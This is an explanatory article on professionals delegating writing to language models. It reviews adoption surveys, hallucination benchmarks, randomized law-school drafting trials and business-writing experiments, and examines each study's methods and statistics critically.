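# AI-Generated Text in Professional Writing: Time Savings, Quality and Undisclosed Drafting in Law and Business

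## Delegated writing and how its effects are measured

Delegated writing is text that someone signs or sends but did not draft. Politicians and executives employ speechwriters, and law firm partners sign briefs that junior lawyers wrote. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have increasingly delegated drafting to language models, AI systems that produce text from written instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all run on such models. Lawyers use them for client emails, memos, briefs and contracts, consultants and managers for reports and staff messages, and teachers for comments on student work. Researchers study how much time this saves and for whom, whether the writing gets better or worse, and what happens when nobody tells the reader that AI drafted the text.

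### What professionals hand over

Writing is the most common use of AI among American employees who use it at work. In a Gallup survey, 51% of these employees said they used it for writing and editing, and 49% for search and research (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

A survey by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms, gives a finer breakdown for law. LawSites (2026), a legal technology news site, reports that among respondents who use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 58% use them to draft correspondence, 43% to draft documents, 39% to draft templates and 37% to edit. Among users of tools built for lawyers, drafting documents is more common than drafting correspondence, at 49% versus 43%. 8am (2026) interprets this as a sign that lawyers keep confidential material away from general-purpose tools, though letters to clients also contain confidential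 material.

ChatGPT message logs suggest less drafting and more editing than surveys do. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarizing a study of consumer ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025, reported that writing made up 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of those asked for changes to existing text. David Deming, a co-author of the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that "most of the 'writing' usage isn't just writing" and gave cutting 1,000 words to 800 as an example. The surveys and logs can both be accurate, since surveys count people who ever draft with a model and logs count requests. The study also grouped summarizing with editing, so the two-thirds figure does not mean that professionals wrote that share of their first drafts themselves.

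How much help a writer takes matters at least as much as whether they take any. The lightest use is polishing, as when a manager pastes in a finished email and asks for shorter sentences. In heavier use, the model writes a draft from notes and the professional edits it. In the heaviest, the model produces near-final text, which the professional reads or skims before sending. A writer who asks only for polishing has already decided what to say, but a model that writes the first draft also sets the initial content, order and emphasis, and an editor may never notice what it left out.

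Different degrees of AI help with writing are hard to separate. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that AI can change a text's content as well as its form, and that writers use it for planning, gathering information, drafting and reviewing. To keep the degrees apart, researchers in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) had to restrict how participants used it. One group could use ChatGPT only on its sentences, and the researchers instructed the chatbot not to add content or extend the meaning, a stricter instruction than most people give at work. A second group could use it only for ideas and wrote every word alone, a third could use it for both, and a fourth had no AI.

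*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) offers a more detailed scale, with six levels that describe how a passage was produced. G0 is text produced without generative AI, and G1 is AI-assisted completion. The model writes from a short prompt at G2, from a detailed prompt that might set out the audience, structure and argument at G3, and through a conversation at G4. G5 covers designed workflows with several steps. The levels do not measure how carefully anyone read the text afterwards, so a G5 contract that a lawyer checks line by line may be safer than a G2 email that nobody rereads.

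### How this differs from human ghostwriting

Law firm partners have long signed drafts written by other people, and a partner answers for a brief whoever wrote it. That responsibility is the same when a language model writes the draft, even if other aspects of delegated writing have changed.

A junior lawyer who drafts a document shares responsibility for it with the partner who signs it. The junior has a license, a job and a reputation to lose, and the partner can ask why they cited a case or how sure they are about an argument. Nobody can discipline or dismiss a language model for a bad memo, so the whole responsibility falls on the person who signs, who may have done the least work on it. Supervisors also learn which juniors' work needs close checking. A muddled draft has traditionally been a sign that its author had not understood the problem, but a model's prose tends to be equally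 smooth whether the content is right or wrong.

Near-final text from a model also changes the reader's position, because it may imply judgments that no person made. A client who receives a partner's memo may guess that an associate drafted it, but will assume that some lawyer read the cases and formed a view. An audience at a company meeting may know that the chief executive has a speechwriter, but still assume that the executive chose to say these things. A pupil told that the third paragraph loses the thread assumes that the teacher read that far. The risk that no person made the implied judgment is greatest in undisclosed drafting, which means sending text written in substantial part by a model without telling the reader.

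A professional who properly checks a draft against sources, facts or a standard before it goes out does seem to supply that judgment, and then it hardly matters who typed the sentences. But this depends on the checking, and the reader usually cannot see whether any took place. Clients may not even learn that a model was involved. In a survey by Bloomberg Law (2026), four in ten respondents at law firms said their firms do not disclose lawyers' AI use on client bills.

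### Why fluent text can be false

Developers train a language model on a large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. When someone asks for a memo, the model writes it piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. This basic procedure does not include looking up facts. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation, with plausible parties and a plausible year, for a case that does not exist. A false statement, source or quotation that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

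Two techniques reduce the problem. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a collection of documents, such as a database of court decisions, and passes the best matches to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This makes invented sources less likely, but the search can miss the decisive document, and the model can misdescribe a document it receives. The second technique is to use a reasoning model, which developers have trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with problems that require several inferences and gives the model a chance to correct mistakes, but it cannot supply a fact that is missing from both the training data and the documents.

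The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tracks how often models guess. Its test, AA-Omniscience, launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a main score that penalized wrong answers, because ordinary scoring encourages models to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

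Guessing is still common by that measure in autumn 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 50% each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

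These figures show that a user cannot count on a leading model to decline to answer when it lacks the answer, and that the choice of model makes a large difference. They do not measure the share of false sentences in a typical memo. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, so it amounts to a little under 5% of all questions. The test also consists of hard factual questions, whereas a request to shorten a letter gives a model far fewer opportunities to invent something.

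Newer models do not always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, even though accuracy improved by ten points. The September numbers are only roughly comparable with the later ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set in October.

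Legal drafts can also contain errors other than hallucinations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the nonprofit Free Law Project, groups errors by how they can be caught. A free lookup tool catches citations to nonexistent cases, which account for most of the publicity and many of the more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material. If a case is real, somebody has to read it to check that it supports the point. A citator, a service that tracks the later history of decisions, shows whether a later court overturned it. If the draft concedes a point unnecessarily, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Checking for the errors that the lookup tool misses can take up some of the time the draft saved.

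### How researchers measure the effects

People who write with AI differ from people who do not, so simple comparisons between them can mislead. In Gallup's data, 90% of employees who use AI for seven or more purposes say it has improved their productivity, compared with 45% of those who use it for one or two. Kemp points out that employees who see more value in AI may be more likely to find further uses for it, so the pattern does not prove that wider use causes the gain.

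Researchers assign the tool at random so that skill, enthusiasm and workload should be about equal in the groups with and without it. Any difference beyond what chance would produce is then due to the tool. In a laboratory-style experiment, everyone writes the same memo. In a workplace trial, an employer gives licenses to a random part of its staff, who then do their usual work. The workplace trial is more realistic but gives researchers far less control over what people write and how.

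In workplace trials many people ignore the tool, so there are two different effects to report. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone who received the offer, whether or not they took it up. The effect among users is an estimate for those who used the tool because of the offer. In the simplest case, researchers get the second from the first by dividing:

effect among users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using the tool with the offer − share using it without)

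Suppose a firm gives licenses to a random half of its staff. Of those with a license, 60% use the tool, and 10% of the others use it anyway. If the licensed half spends an average of 15 minutes less on email each week, the intention-to-treat effect is 15 minutes. Dividing that by the difference in use between the two groups (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5) gives an effect among users of 30 minutes, assuming a license affects email time only through use of the tool. The 15-minute figure is probably more useful to a manager deciding whether to buy licenses for everyone. The 30-minute figure better describes the tool's effect on people who take it up, and those who didn't use it might have gained less.

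Researchers measuring time savings have to decide when to stop the clock. If they stop it when a participant submits a draft, they miss any later checking and any extra time the recipient may need to understand a padded report. Outside experiments, researchers use software records or ask people to estimate. In Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, the frequent users surveyed say they spend less time searching and writing, but their impressions may not match software records.

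Studies of quality usually use blind grading, in which graders score each piece without knowing who wrote it or whether AI was used, because a grader's opinion of AI can otherwise affect the scores. Blinding is rarely perfect, since experienced readers may recognize a model's style. Grades also cover only what the graders examined, so someone scoring a brief for clarity and organization will miss a false citation unless instructed to look it up. Results are specific to the models that participants used, and by the time a careful trial is published, its model may be two generations old.

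### How many professionals use AI

Estimates of AI use at work range from 16% to 83%, depending on who answers and what counts as use. The main series covering the whole workforce is Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which uses a random sample of employees. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults, including self-employed and gig workers. Sources on lawyers include 8am's survey, Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), the State Bar of Texas's poll of its members (2026), and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026).

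| Survey | Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Daily | 16% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | A few times a week or more | 32% |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | US workers | At least monthly | 45% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| State Bar of Texas, 2026 | Texas attorneys | Any use | 62% |
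| 8am, autumn 2025 | Legal professionals | General-purpose tools for work | 69% |
| Law360, 2026 | Attorneys at law firms | At least once a week | 70% |
| Bloomberg Law, June 2026 | Lawyers | Any use at work | 83% |

Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from different thresholds for how often respondents use AI. The Gallup and Northeastern figures form a consistent order when arranged by frequency of use. The lawyer surveys also agree more closely when compared at similar thresholds. In 8am's survey, 19% of respondents say they never use generative AI, so 81% use it at least occasionally, close to Bloomberg Law's 83%. 8am's categories for weekly use or more add up to 71%, close to Law360's 70%.

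The samples still differ considerably. 8am's respondents include paralegals and office staff, and 83% of them work alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. Bloomberg Law surveyed practitioners in firms and corporate legal departments. Lawyers interested in AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, which may push the figures up. The Texas result is the lowest of the four, but it also shows use doubling from 30% in 2024.

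Surveys of firms produce different figures again. *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that all 40 of the firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology said they used legal AI tools in 2025, but a firm can have a tool that most of its lawyers never use. Individual use can also exceed firm adoption. In 8am's survey, 69% of individuals had adopted general-purpose tools, compared with 46% of firms, and 8am infers that many people use them without their firm's approval. That inference is weakened because 45% of the respondents are solo practitioners, who don't need a firm's approval.

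None of these surveys measures how much professional text a model wrote. A lawyer who once asked ChatGPT for a synonym counts toward the 83% just as much as one who sends out model-written letters every day.

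## Experiments with legal drafting

Three randomized trials at American law schools tested whether using a language model helps lawyers work faster or write better, which cannot be determined from the number of users. In each trial, researchers set the assignments, randomly chose which ones each participant could use AI for, and graded the results. All the participants were students. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, co-wrote all three papers, so the trials share many strengths and limitations.

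### GPT-4 in 2023

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first trial, run in summer 2023 at the University of Minnesota Law School. The researchers enrolled 60 students, replaced 22 who dropped out, and finished with 59. Each student received a flat $300, so nobody earned more by working slowly. The students first watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4, which was the most advanced general-purpose model available at the time.

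Each student completed four assignments of the kind a junior lawyer might get:

- a complaint to start a federal lawsuit, with the legal elements of each claim supplied
- a two-page contract between a homeowner and a housepainter
- a one-page section of an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk, which required legal research
- a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product, based on four supplied cases

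One group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook section and the memo. The researchers told students to imagine a client worried about fees and to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. The students' self-recorded times therefore include whatever checking they thought necessary, but not a supervisor's review. For each task, one researcher blind-graded all the submissions without seeing how long anyone had taken.

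| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4.0) | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 12% |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but the contract was the only task with a statistically significant improvement in grade, about two-thirds of the gap between a B and a B+. Average time for the four tasks combined fell from 512 minutes to 415, or 19%. The overall percentage is lower than those for three of the tasks because the memo took almost half the working time and had the smallest percentage saving. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the average saving on the complaint was 39 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 64.

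Choi and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 helped the weakest students most on the complaint and the contract. They based this on how well a student's unaided grade on one task predicted the same student's grade on another. Without GPT-4, a student who scored one grade point higher on the comparison task tended to score 0.66 points higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, that gap shrank to 0.16, and for the contract it shrank from 0.56 to 0.19. Slow and fast students, however, saved roughly the same amount of time.

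The evidence for this leveling effect is weaker than it appears from those numbers. Students who drafted the complaint unaided had also drafted the contract unaided, so the researchers could predict one drafting grade from another. Students who drafted the complaint with GPT-4 had done only the handbook section and the memo unaided, which may not predict drafting skill well. Even without AI, memo grades barely predicted handbook grades. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed each task predicts the others equally well. If that is wrong, some of the leveling comes from the choice of tasks.

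In a survey after the tasks, but before they knew their grades, students ranked the four tasks by how much GPT-4 had helped. Their ranking exactly matched the order of the grade gains, with the contract first and the memo last. This suggests that people can learn fairly quickly where a tool is useful, at least when they have just worked both with and without it.

### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

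*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, which compared unaided work with work done using two newer kinds of tool: o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Vincent AI, vLex's legal research product, which uses RAG. The experiment ran in October 2024 with 127 students from the Universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The researchers rotated the tools among three groups so that every task was done with each tool and without AI.

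According to *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the team's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, law professors scored each submission from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The team measured overall quality as the average of the five scores, and students reported how many minutes they spent. The team filed the entry about six weeks after the experiment ended, so it gives less assurance than an entry filed beforehand that the measures were chosen before the team saw the data.

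The six tasks included an ordinary client email and more formal documents. The table combines the results by task from Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* with the ranges from LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Law360 also describes the grading as blind. Both outlets worked from the 2025 draft of the paper.

| Task | Quality with o1-preview | Quality with Vincent AI |
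|---|---|---|
| Email to a client | No significant gain | Better |
| Memo to a partner | Better | Better |
| Analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Motion to consolidate cases | Better | Better |
| Persuasive letter on a non-compete clause | Better | No significant gain |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| **Size of the quality gains** | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
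| **Time saved, in five of the six tasks** | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |

These quality gains are larger and more widespread than those with GPT-4. According to LawSites, they were concentrated in litigation work and did not extend to the one transactional task, the non-disclosure agreement. In the 2023 trial, however, the contract task improved most. Each trial included only one contract, so neither result shows which branch of law generally benefits more.

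Presentation also counts for much of the overall score. Organization, clarity and professionalism make up three of its five parts, so a one-point rise on each would lift overall quality by 0.6 points even if the legal content stayed the same. Much of the improvement came from these three parts. O1-preview improved the legal analysis in three tasks, but it raised accuracy only in the complaint analysis, where students worked from a single supplied document. Vincent AI had mixed effects on accuracy and lowered it in one task.

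According to Law360, the paper's count of hallucinations was 11 in work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent AI and four without AI. Students can misstate sources without using AI. If everyone finished all six tasks, each condition had 254 submissions, or about one hallucination for every 23 submissions with o1-preview, 85 with Vincent AI and 64 without AI. The difference between three and four is not meaningful, and even the gap between 11 and four is only suggestive, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time by chance if o1-preview made no difference. The counts are consistent with the expectation that giving a model real sources reduces hallucinations, but they are too small to establish by how much.

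The headline figures from this trial concern "productivity", which the researchers defined as the overall quality score divided by the minutes spent. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose an unaided student writes a memo that scores 4.0 and takes 100 minutes, and a student with AI writes one that scores 4.8 in 75 minutes:

without AI: 4.0 ÷ 100 = 0.040 points per minute

with AI: 4.8 ÷ 75 = 0.064 points per minute

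Productivity, measured in quality points per minute, has risen by 60%, although the memo is only 20% better and took 25% less time. A rushed, poor memo can also score higher on this measure than a slow, excellent one. Because the quality scale starts at 1, a worthless memo written in five minutes scores 0.2 points per minute, while a perfect 7 that takes an hour scores about 0.12.

Schwarcz and colleagues report significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The 2025 draft of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The highest of these gains seem larger than the separate results for quality and time allow. Even if o1-preview's largest quality gain (28%) and largest time saving (28%) had occurred in the same task, productivity would have risen by only 78% (1.28 / 0.72 = 1.78).

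The probable explanation is that the researchers calculated points per minute for each submission and then averaged the results, which gives very fast students extra influence. In the invented example, if two students with AI both scored 4.8 but took 30 and 120 minutes, their average time would still be 75 minutes. Their average productivity, however, would be 0.10 points per minute, 150% above the unaided figure instead of 60%. For a law firm, the separate figures for time and quality are a safer guide to what the tools would change.

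The students' impressions were less reliable than in 2023. They thought o1-preview helped more with speed and Vincent AI helped more with quality, which Law360 reports is somewhat at odds with the measured results. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex gave students free access to their products but gave the project no money, according to the funding statement in *AI-Powered Lawyering*.

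### Does the benefit last when the AI is gone?

Lawyers need to understand the law to answer a judge's questions, and students who draft faster with AI may understand it less well. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, posted in April 2026. They predicted that students who had used AI to digest unfamiliar material would struggle once they lost access to the AI.

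About 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota took part in fall 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper and sells AI training to lawyers, sets out the four stages:

1. **Synthesis (75 minutes).** Students read five sources and wrote a memo explaining the legal rule that emerged from them. Half used Gemini and half worked without AI.
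2. **Comprehension (10 minutes).** Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. **Application (60 minutes).** Everyone wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation. Nobody had AI, but students could consult their own synthesis memos.
4. **Revision (20 minutes).** Everyone used Gemini to revise the second memo.

The subject was servitudes on personal property, an obscure area of law covering restrictions that stay attached to goods when they change hands. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students in the AI group were told to upload the sources, ask Gemini for a synthesis, check it against the originals and ask follow-up questions.

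The AI group's synthesis memos were 50% to 70% better and took less time, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Early AI use did not reduce comprehension, and the AI group also wrote better application memos when nobody had AI, contrary to the prediction about the later stages.

When the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's synthesis memo, the AI group's advantage in the application stage disappeared. Schwarcz infers that Gemini helped students understand the rules and that they then used this knowledge in the application stage.

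The AI group may instead have done better because they had better notes, since students could keep their synthesis memos beside them. Accounting for the quality of the synthesis memo would remove the advantage in that case too. The closed-book quiz is a cleaner test of what students had learned, and the reported result was that AI did no harm, though the quiz had only six questions. A version of the trial that took away the synthesis memos before the application stage could separate the two explanations. The difference may not matter to a lawyer writing at a desk, who usually has good notes to hand, but it would matter more in a hearing.

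The experiment also lasted only three hours. In the interview, Schwarcz says the biggest risk is losing skills over the long term or never developing them, and that there are still no data on this. He bans AI in his first-year classes because of that risk.

### Why revision made some strong memos worse

In the final stage, weak memos improved with Gemini, but some of the strongest got worse. Midwest Frontier AI quotes the paper as finding "a modest deterioration" in many cases. The researchers had not expected this decline either. They thought Gemini would improve everyone's memo, and weak memos most of all.

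The reported gains for weak memos and declines for strong ones may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. A memo's score depends partly on its quality and partly on chance, such as a grader's mood or a lenient reading of one paragraph. The top-scoring memos are more likely than others to have had good luck, which a second round of grading will not usually repeat. If 80% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between memos and the rest were noise, a memo that scored two points above average would be expected to score only 1.6 points above average when regraded, even if nobody had changed a word. Low-scoring memos would rise for the same reason, so noise alone can produce the reported pattern.

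Grading noise is the only relevant source of luck here, because students were revising a memo they had already written. A student who happened to spot a clever argument in the third stage still had it in the fourth. The effect should therefore be smaller than it would be between two separate assignments, and smaller again if the same grader made the same misjudgment twice. A group that revised without AI would have helped to show how much of the decline this effect explains, but everyone revised with Gemini. The researchers could still use one set of graders' scores to identify the strong memos and a second set of graders' scores to measure how much those memos changed.

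Schwarcz speculates that fatigue and time pressure explain the result. Students revised their memos at the end of an intensive session, with money at stake and only 20 minutes to work. He thinks tired students accepted changes that blurred their meaning or added repetition. Writers have trouble noticing such problems in their own work because they already know what they meant. But weaker students were just as rushed and still improved, so time pressure cannot be the full explanation. Careless edits must also do more damage to a memo that is already precise.

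A third possibility is that a model's edits bring any draft closer to the quality of the model's own typical work. If Gemini's typical memo would score 5 out of 7, accepting most of its changes will move a student's draft nearer to 5, whether it started at 3 or at 6. This would happen even if the student was rested and had plenty of time, as long as they trusted the model too much.

Earlier results help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Schwarcz says that o1-preview and Vincent AI had helped strong students as well as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a newer model, so a lack of capability probably doesn't explain the decline. In the earlier trial, students had the tool from the start of a task, but here they used it on a memo they had already thought through. This suggests that the decline had something to do with late revision, although the two trials also differed in their tasks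 and time limits.

Regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the decline, and the size of any real harm is unknown. But real harm is plausible, because changing "may" to "will" in a contract or legal argument can alter the meaning while making the sentence sound better. A lawyer with a careful draft can reduce the risk with little effort by asking the model for suggestions and accepting them one at a time, instead of replacing the whole text.

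### Contract drafts by lawyers and by AI tools

The trials compare people with and without AI. A September 2025 study by LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group founded by the lawyer Anna Guo, also tested 13 AI tools on their own against in-house commercial lawyers. The lawyers had an average of ten years' experience, so the study complements experiments on students. The 30 drafting tasks came from practicing lawyers.

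A draft passed the main measure, reliability, if it followed the instructions, got the facts right and was legally adequate. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports that 56.7% of lawyers' drafts and 57% of AI tools' drafts passed. Lawyers working with AI reached 61.5%. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3%, and the best lawyer scored 70%. Products built for lawyers did no better than general-purpose ones, at 57.6% versus 58.3%.

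Some of these comparisons depend on very few drafts. On 30 tasks, the best tool's 73.3% pass rate is 22 passes and the best lawyer's 70% is 21, a difference of one task. LawSites reports 450 drafts in total, or 15 per task. If all 13 tools attempted every task, about two of the 15 were written by humans. The results can show that leading tools performed in the same range as experienced lawyers, but not which group performed better.

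The grading also differed from that in the trials. Two AI models judged each draft, and legal experts resolved disagreements and made spot checks, according to HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*. HumanSignal sells the software the team used for the grading. The team adjusted the AI judges to match experts' preferences, but if both judges were biased toward machine-written prose, the experts would notice only in a spot check.

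The AI tools and the lawyers made different kinds of mistakes. LawSites describes one task in which every AI tool correctly reproduced a required 10% penalty clause, but one lawyer wrote 9%. In another, which required combining a template, a term sheet, emails and a screenshot, only the human drafter extracted the full details of the parties. Lawyers were also better at working out what a client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side.

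In high-risk scenarios, legal AI tools added explicit warnings to 83% of drafts and general-purpose tools to 55%, while the lawyers added none. One scenario involved a penalty clause that might be unenforceable under New York law. The lawyers may have missed the problem, as the researchers concluded, or they may have taken a request for a clause literally or been used to raising such concerns by phone or in a covering email.

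The AI tools look most impressive on speed, taking seconds per task while lawyers took nearly 13 minutes. But about 43% of the tools' drafts failed the reliability test, and someone has to find out which ones. The comparison leaves out the time a lawyer spends reading and repairing an AI draft, which may be most of the time the task requires.

The National Law Review's *Behind the 97%* (2025) considers the benchmarking valuable but warns against relying on another widely quoted figure from the same report, that 97% of lawyers use generative AI. That figure came from 72 respondents, whom the team found through direct outreach, LinkedIn and a network of practitioners.

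### From law students to law practice

Second- and third-year students are reasonable stand-ins for new associates, since law firms already give students real assignments over the summer. They are much less like a partner with 20 years' experience. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to gain more from AI because they are better at recognizing a poor answer and asking the right follow-up question. It is also plausible that they would gain less, at least in quality, because their unaided drafts leave less to improve. No randomized drafting trial has settled this. Schwarcz says he would like to run one with practicing attorneys, but he has not been able to raise enough money to pay around 100 of them for three hours' work.

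The 2023 participants had also volunteered for a study of AI at a highly selective school. They were probably more comfortable with the technology than the average lawyer, and they received training before they began. A firm that provides AI licenses without training may not get the same results.

Closed tasks, in which researchers supply the facts and often the law, make grading fair because everyone starts with the same material. They also remove some of the hardest parts of practice, such as getting the facts from a client or discovering partway through that the real dispute is about something else. When the cases are supplied, a model has less opportunity to invent one, and the students in these trials faced no court sanctions if it did. Practicing lawyers have more material to check and a stronger reason to check it, so the time savings in the trials may be higher than lawyers would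 see in work that involves open-ended research. Field studies, such as one in legal aid, cover the ordinary mix of work.

The age of the models, by contrast, may make these experiments understate the benefits of current tools. Choi and colleagues called their results a lower bound on what AI could do for legal efficiency, because tools would improve and lawyers would get more practice with them. They have been right so far about the quality of the text. GPT-4 barely changed grades in 2023, o1-preview and Vincent AI raised them in 2024, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports an improvement of nearly 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The tasks and grading differed, so these results do not establish a trend, but today's models are unlikely to do worse.

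Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contract law students might ask. The professors then judged a mixture of human and AI answers without knowing which was which. The AI systems, working alone, performed about as well as the best human instructor.

The findings about how people behave with AI should stay valid longer. A better model will make fewer bad edits, but a tired lawyer with 20 minutes left will still be inclined to accept them, and may be more inclined to if the model is usually right.

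### Judging an answer on unfamiliar law

In all three trials, expert graders judged the quality of the work. A lawyer at work has to judge it alone, often in an unfamiliar area of law. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that such judgments are harder than they seem, and that this difficulty helps explain why legal practice has changed so little despite what the technology can do.

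They argue that lawyers often fail to understand an AI-generated answer deeply when the issue is complex or new to them. Lawyers who work through the cases themselves learn which points are settled, which precedents conflict and which facts would change the result. If they only read a finished answer, they may follow every sentence without learning this. They then find it difficult to tell whether the answer is good, advise a client on it or adapt the argument when a judge objects. An earlier version of the essay, by Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2025), stresses that this difficulty does not come from hallucinated sources and would remain even if every citation were correct.

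The problem is likely to be worst for junior lawyers, who have less experience to check an answer against. It could also make AI least dependable for lawyers working in unfamiliar fields, who are most tempted to use it because they have more need of a first draft.

The 2026 trial is evidence against a strong version of this claim. Its participants were inexperienced and the law was obscure, yet those who started with AI later applied the rules better than those who did not. The essay's claim may still hold in ordinary practice, because the students had only five sources, were told to read them and could refer back to their memos. An associate who asks a research tool an open question is in a very different position. The trial's result and the essay's claim can both be right if AI helps people understand a small set of sources that they also read, but misleads them when they rely on its answer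 instead of reading.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a tool's design affects how well people can judge its output. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The 2026 paper also reports a randomized trial of an AI assistant for reviewing default judgments in debt collection cases. Courts grant these judgments when the defendant does not respond. The assistant attached highlights and citations to its output so that reviewers could trace it to the documents, and they became faster and more accurate. Reviewing a standard type of case file is a narrower task than drafting and has clearer right answers, so accuracy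 may be harder to improve for a memo or a brief.

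## Experiments with business documents and consulting work

Most business writing lacks the fairly clear right answers of a task like reviewing a default judgment, so experiments on it depend on how experienced readers rate the results. Two experiments from 2023 shaped much of what managers came to expect from AI. Both used models that are now several generations old, and later work has supported some of their findings and complicated others.

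### Short documents with and without ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each wrote two documents typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report, an analysis plan or a delicate email. The assignments took 20 to 30 minutes.

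Everyone wrote the first document without instructions to use AI. The researchers then had a random half sign up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and told them they could use it for the second document. The other half signed up for an unrelated editing program so both groups had the same interruption. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for good work. Three professionals from the same occupation blind-graded each document from 1 to 7.

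On the second document, the control group took an average of 27 minutes and the group offered ChatGPT took 17. Their average grades were 3.80 and 4.53, respectively. These are intention-to-treat comparisons, which group people by whether they were offered ChatGPT, not by whether they used it. Only 80% of those offered ChatGPT used it, and so did 10% to 20% of the control group. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the time saved was 11 minutes. Dividing that by the gap in use (0.6 to 0.7) gives a saving of roughly 16 to 18 minutes for people who used ChatGPT because of the offer.

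ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers. In the control group, someone who scored one point higher than a colleague on the first document typically scored 0.41 points higher on the second. In the group offered ChatGPT, the difference was 0.14 points. Writers with low first grades gained one or two points, while those with high first grades kept their grades and finished about ten minutes sooner. This is stronger evidence of a narrowing gap than the Minnesota law trial provides, because both groups had a comparable first document as a baseline.

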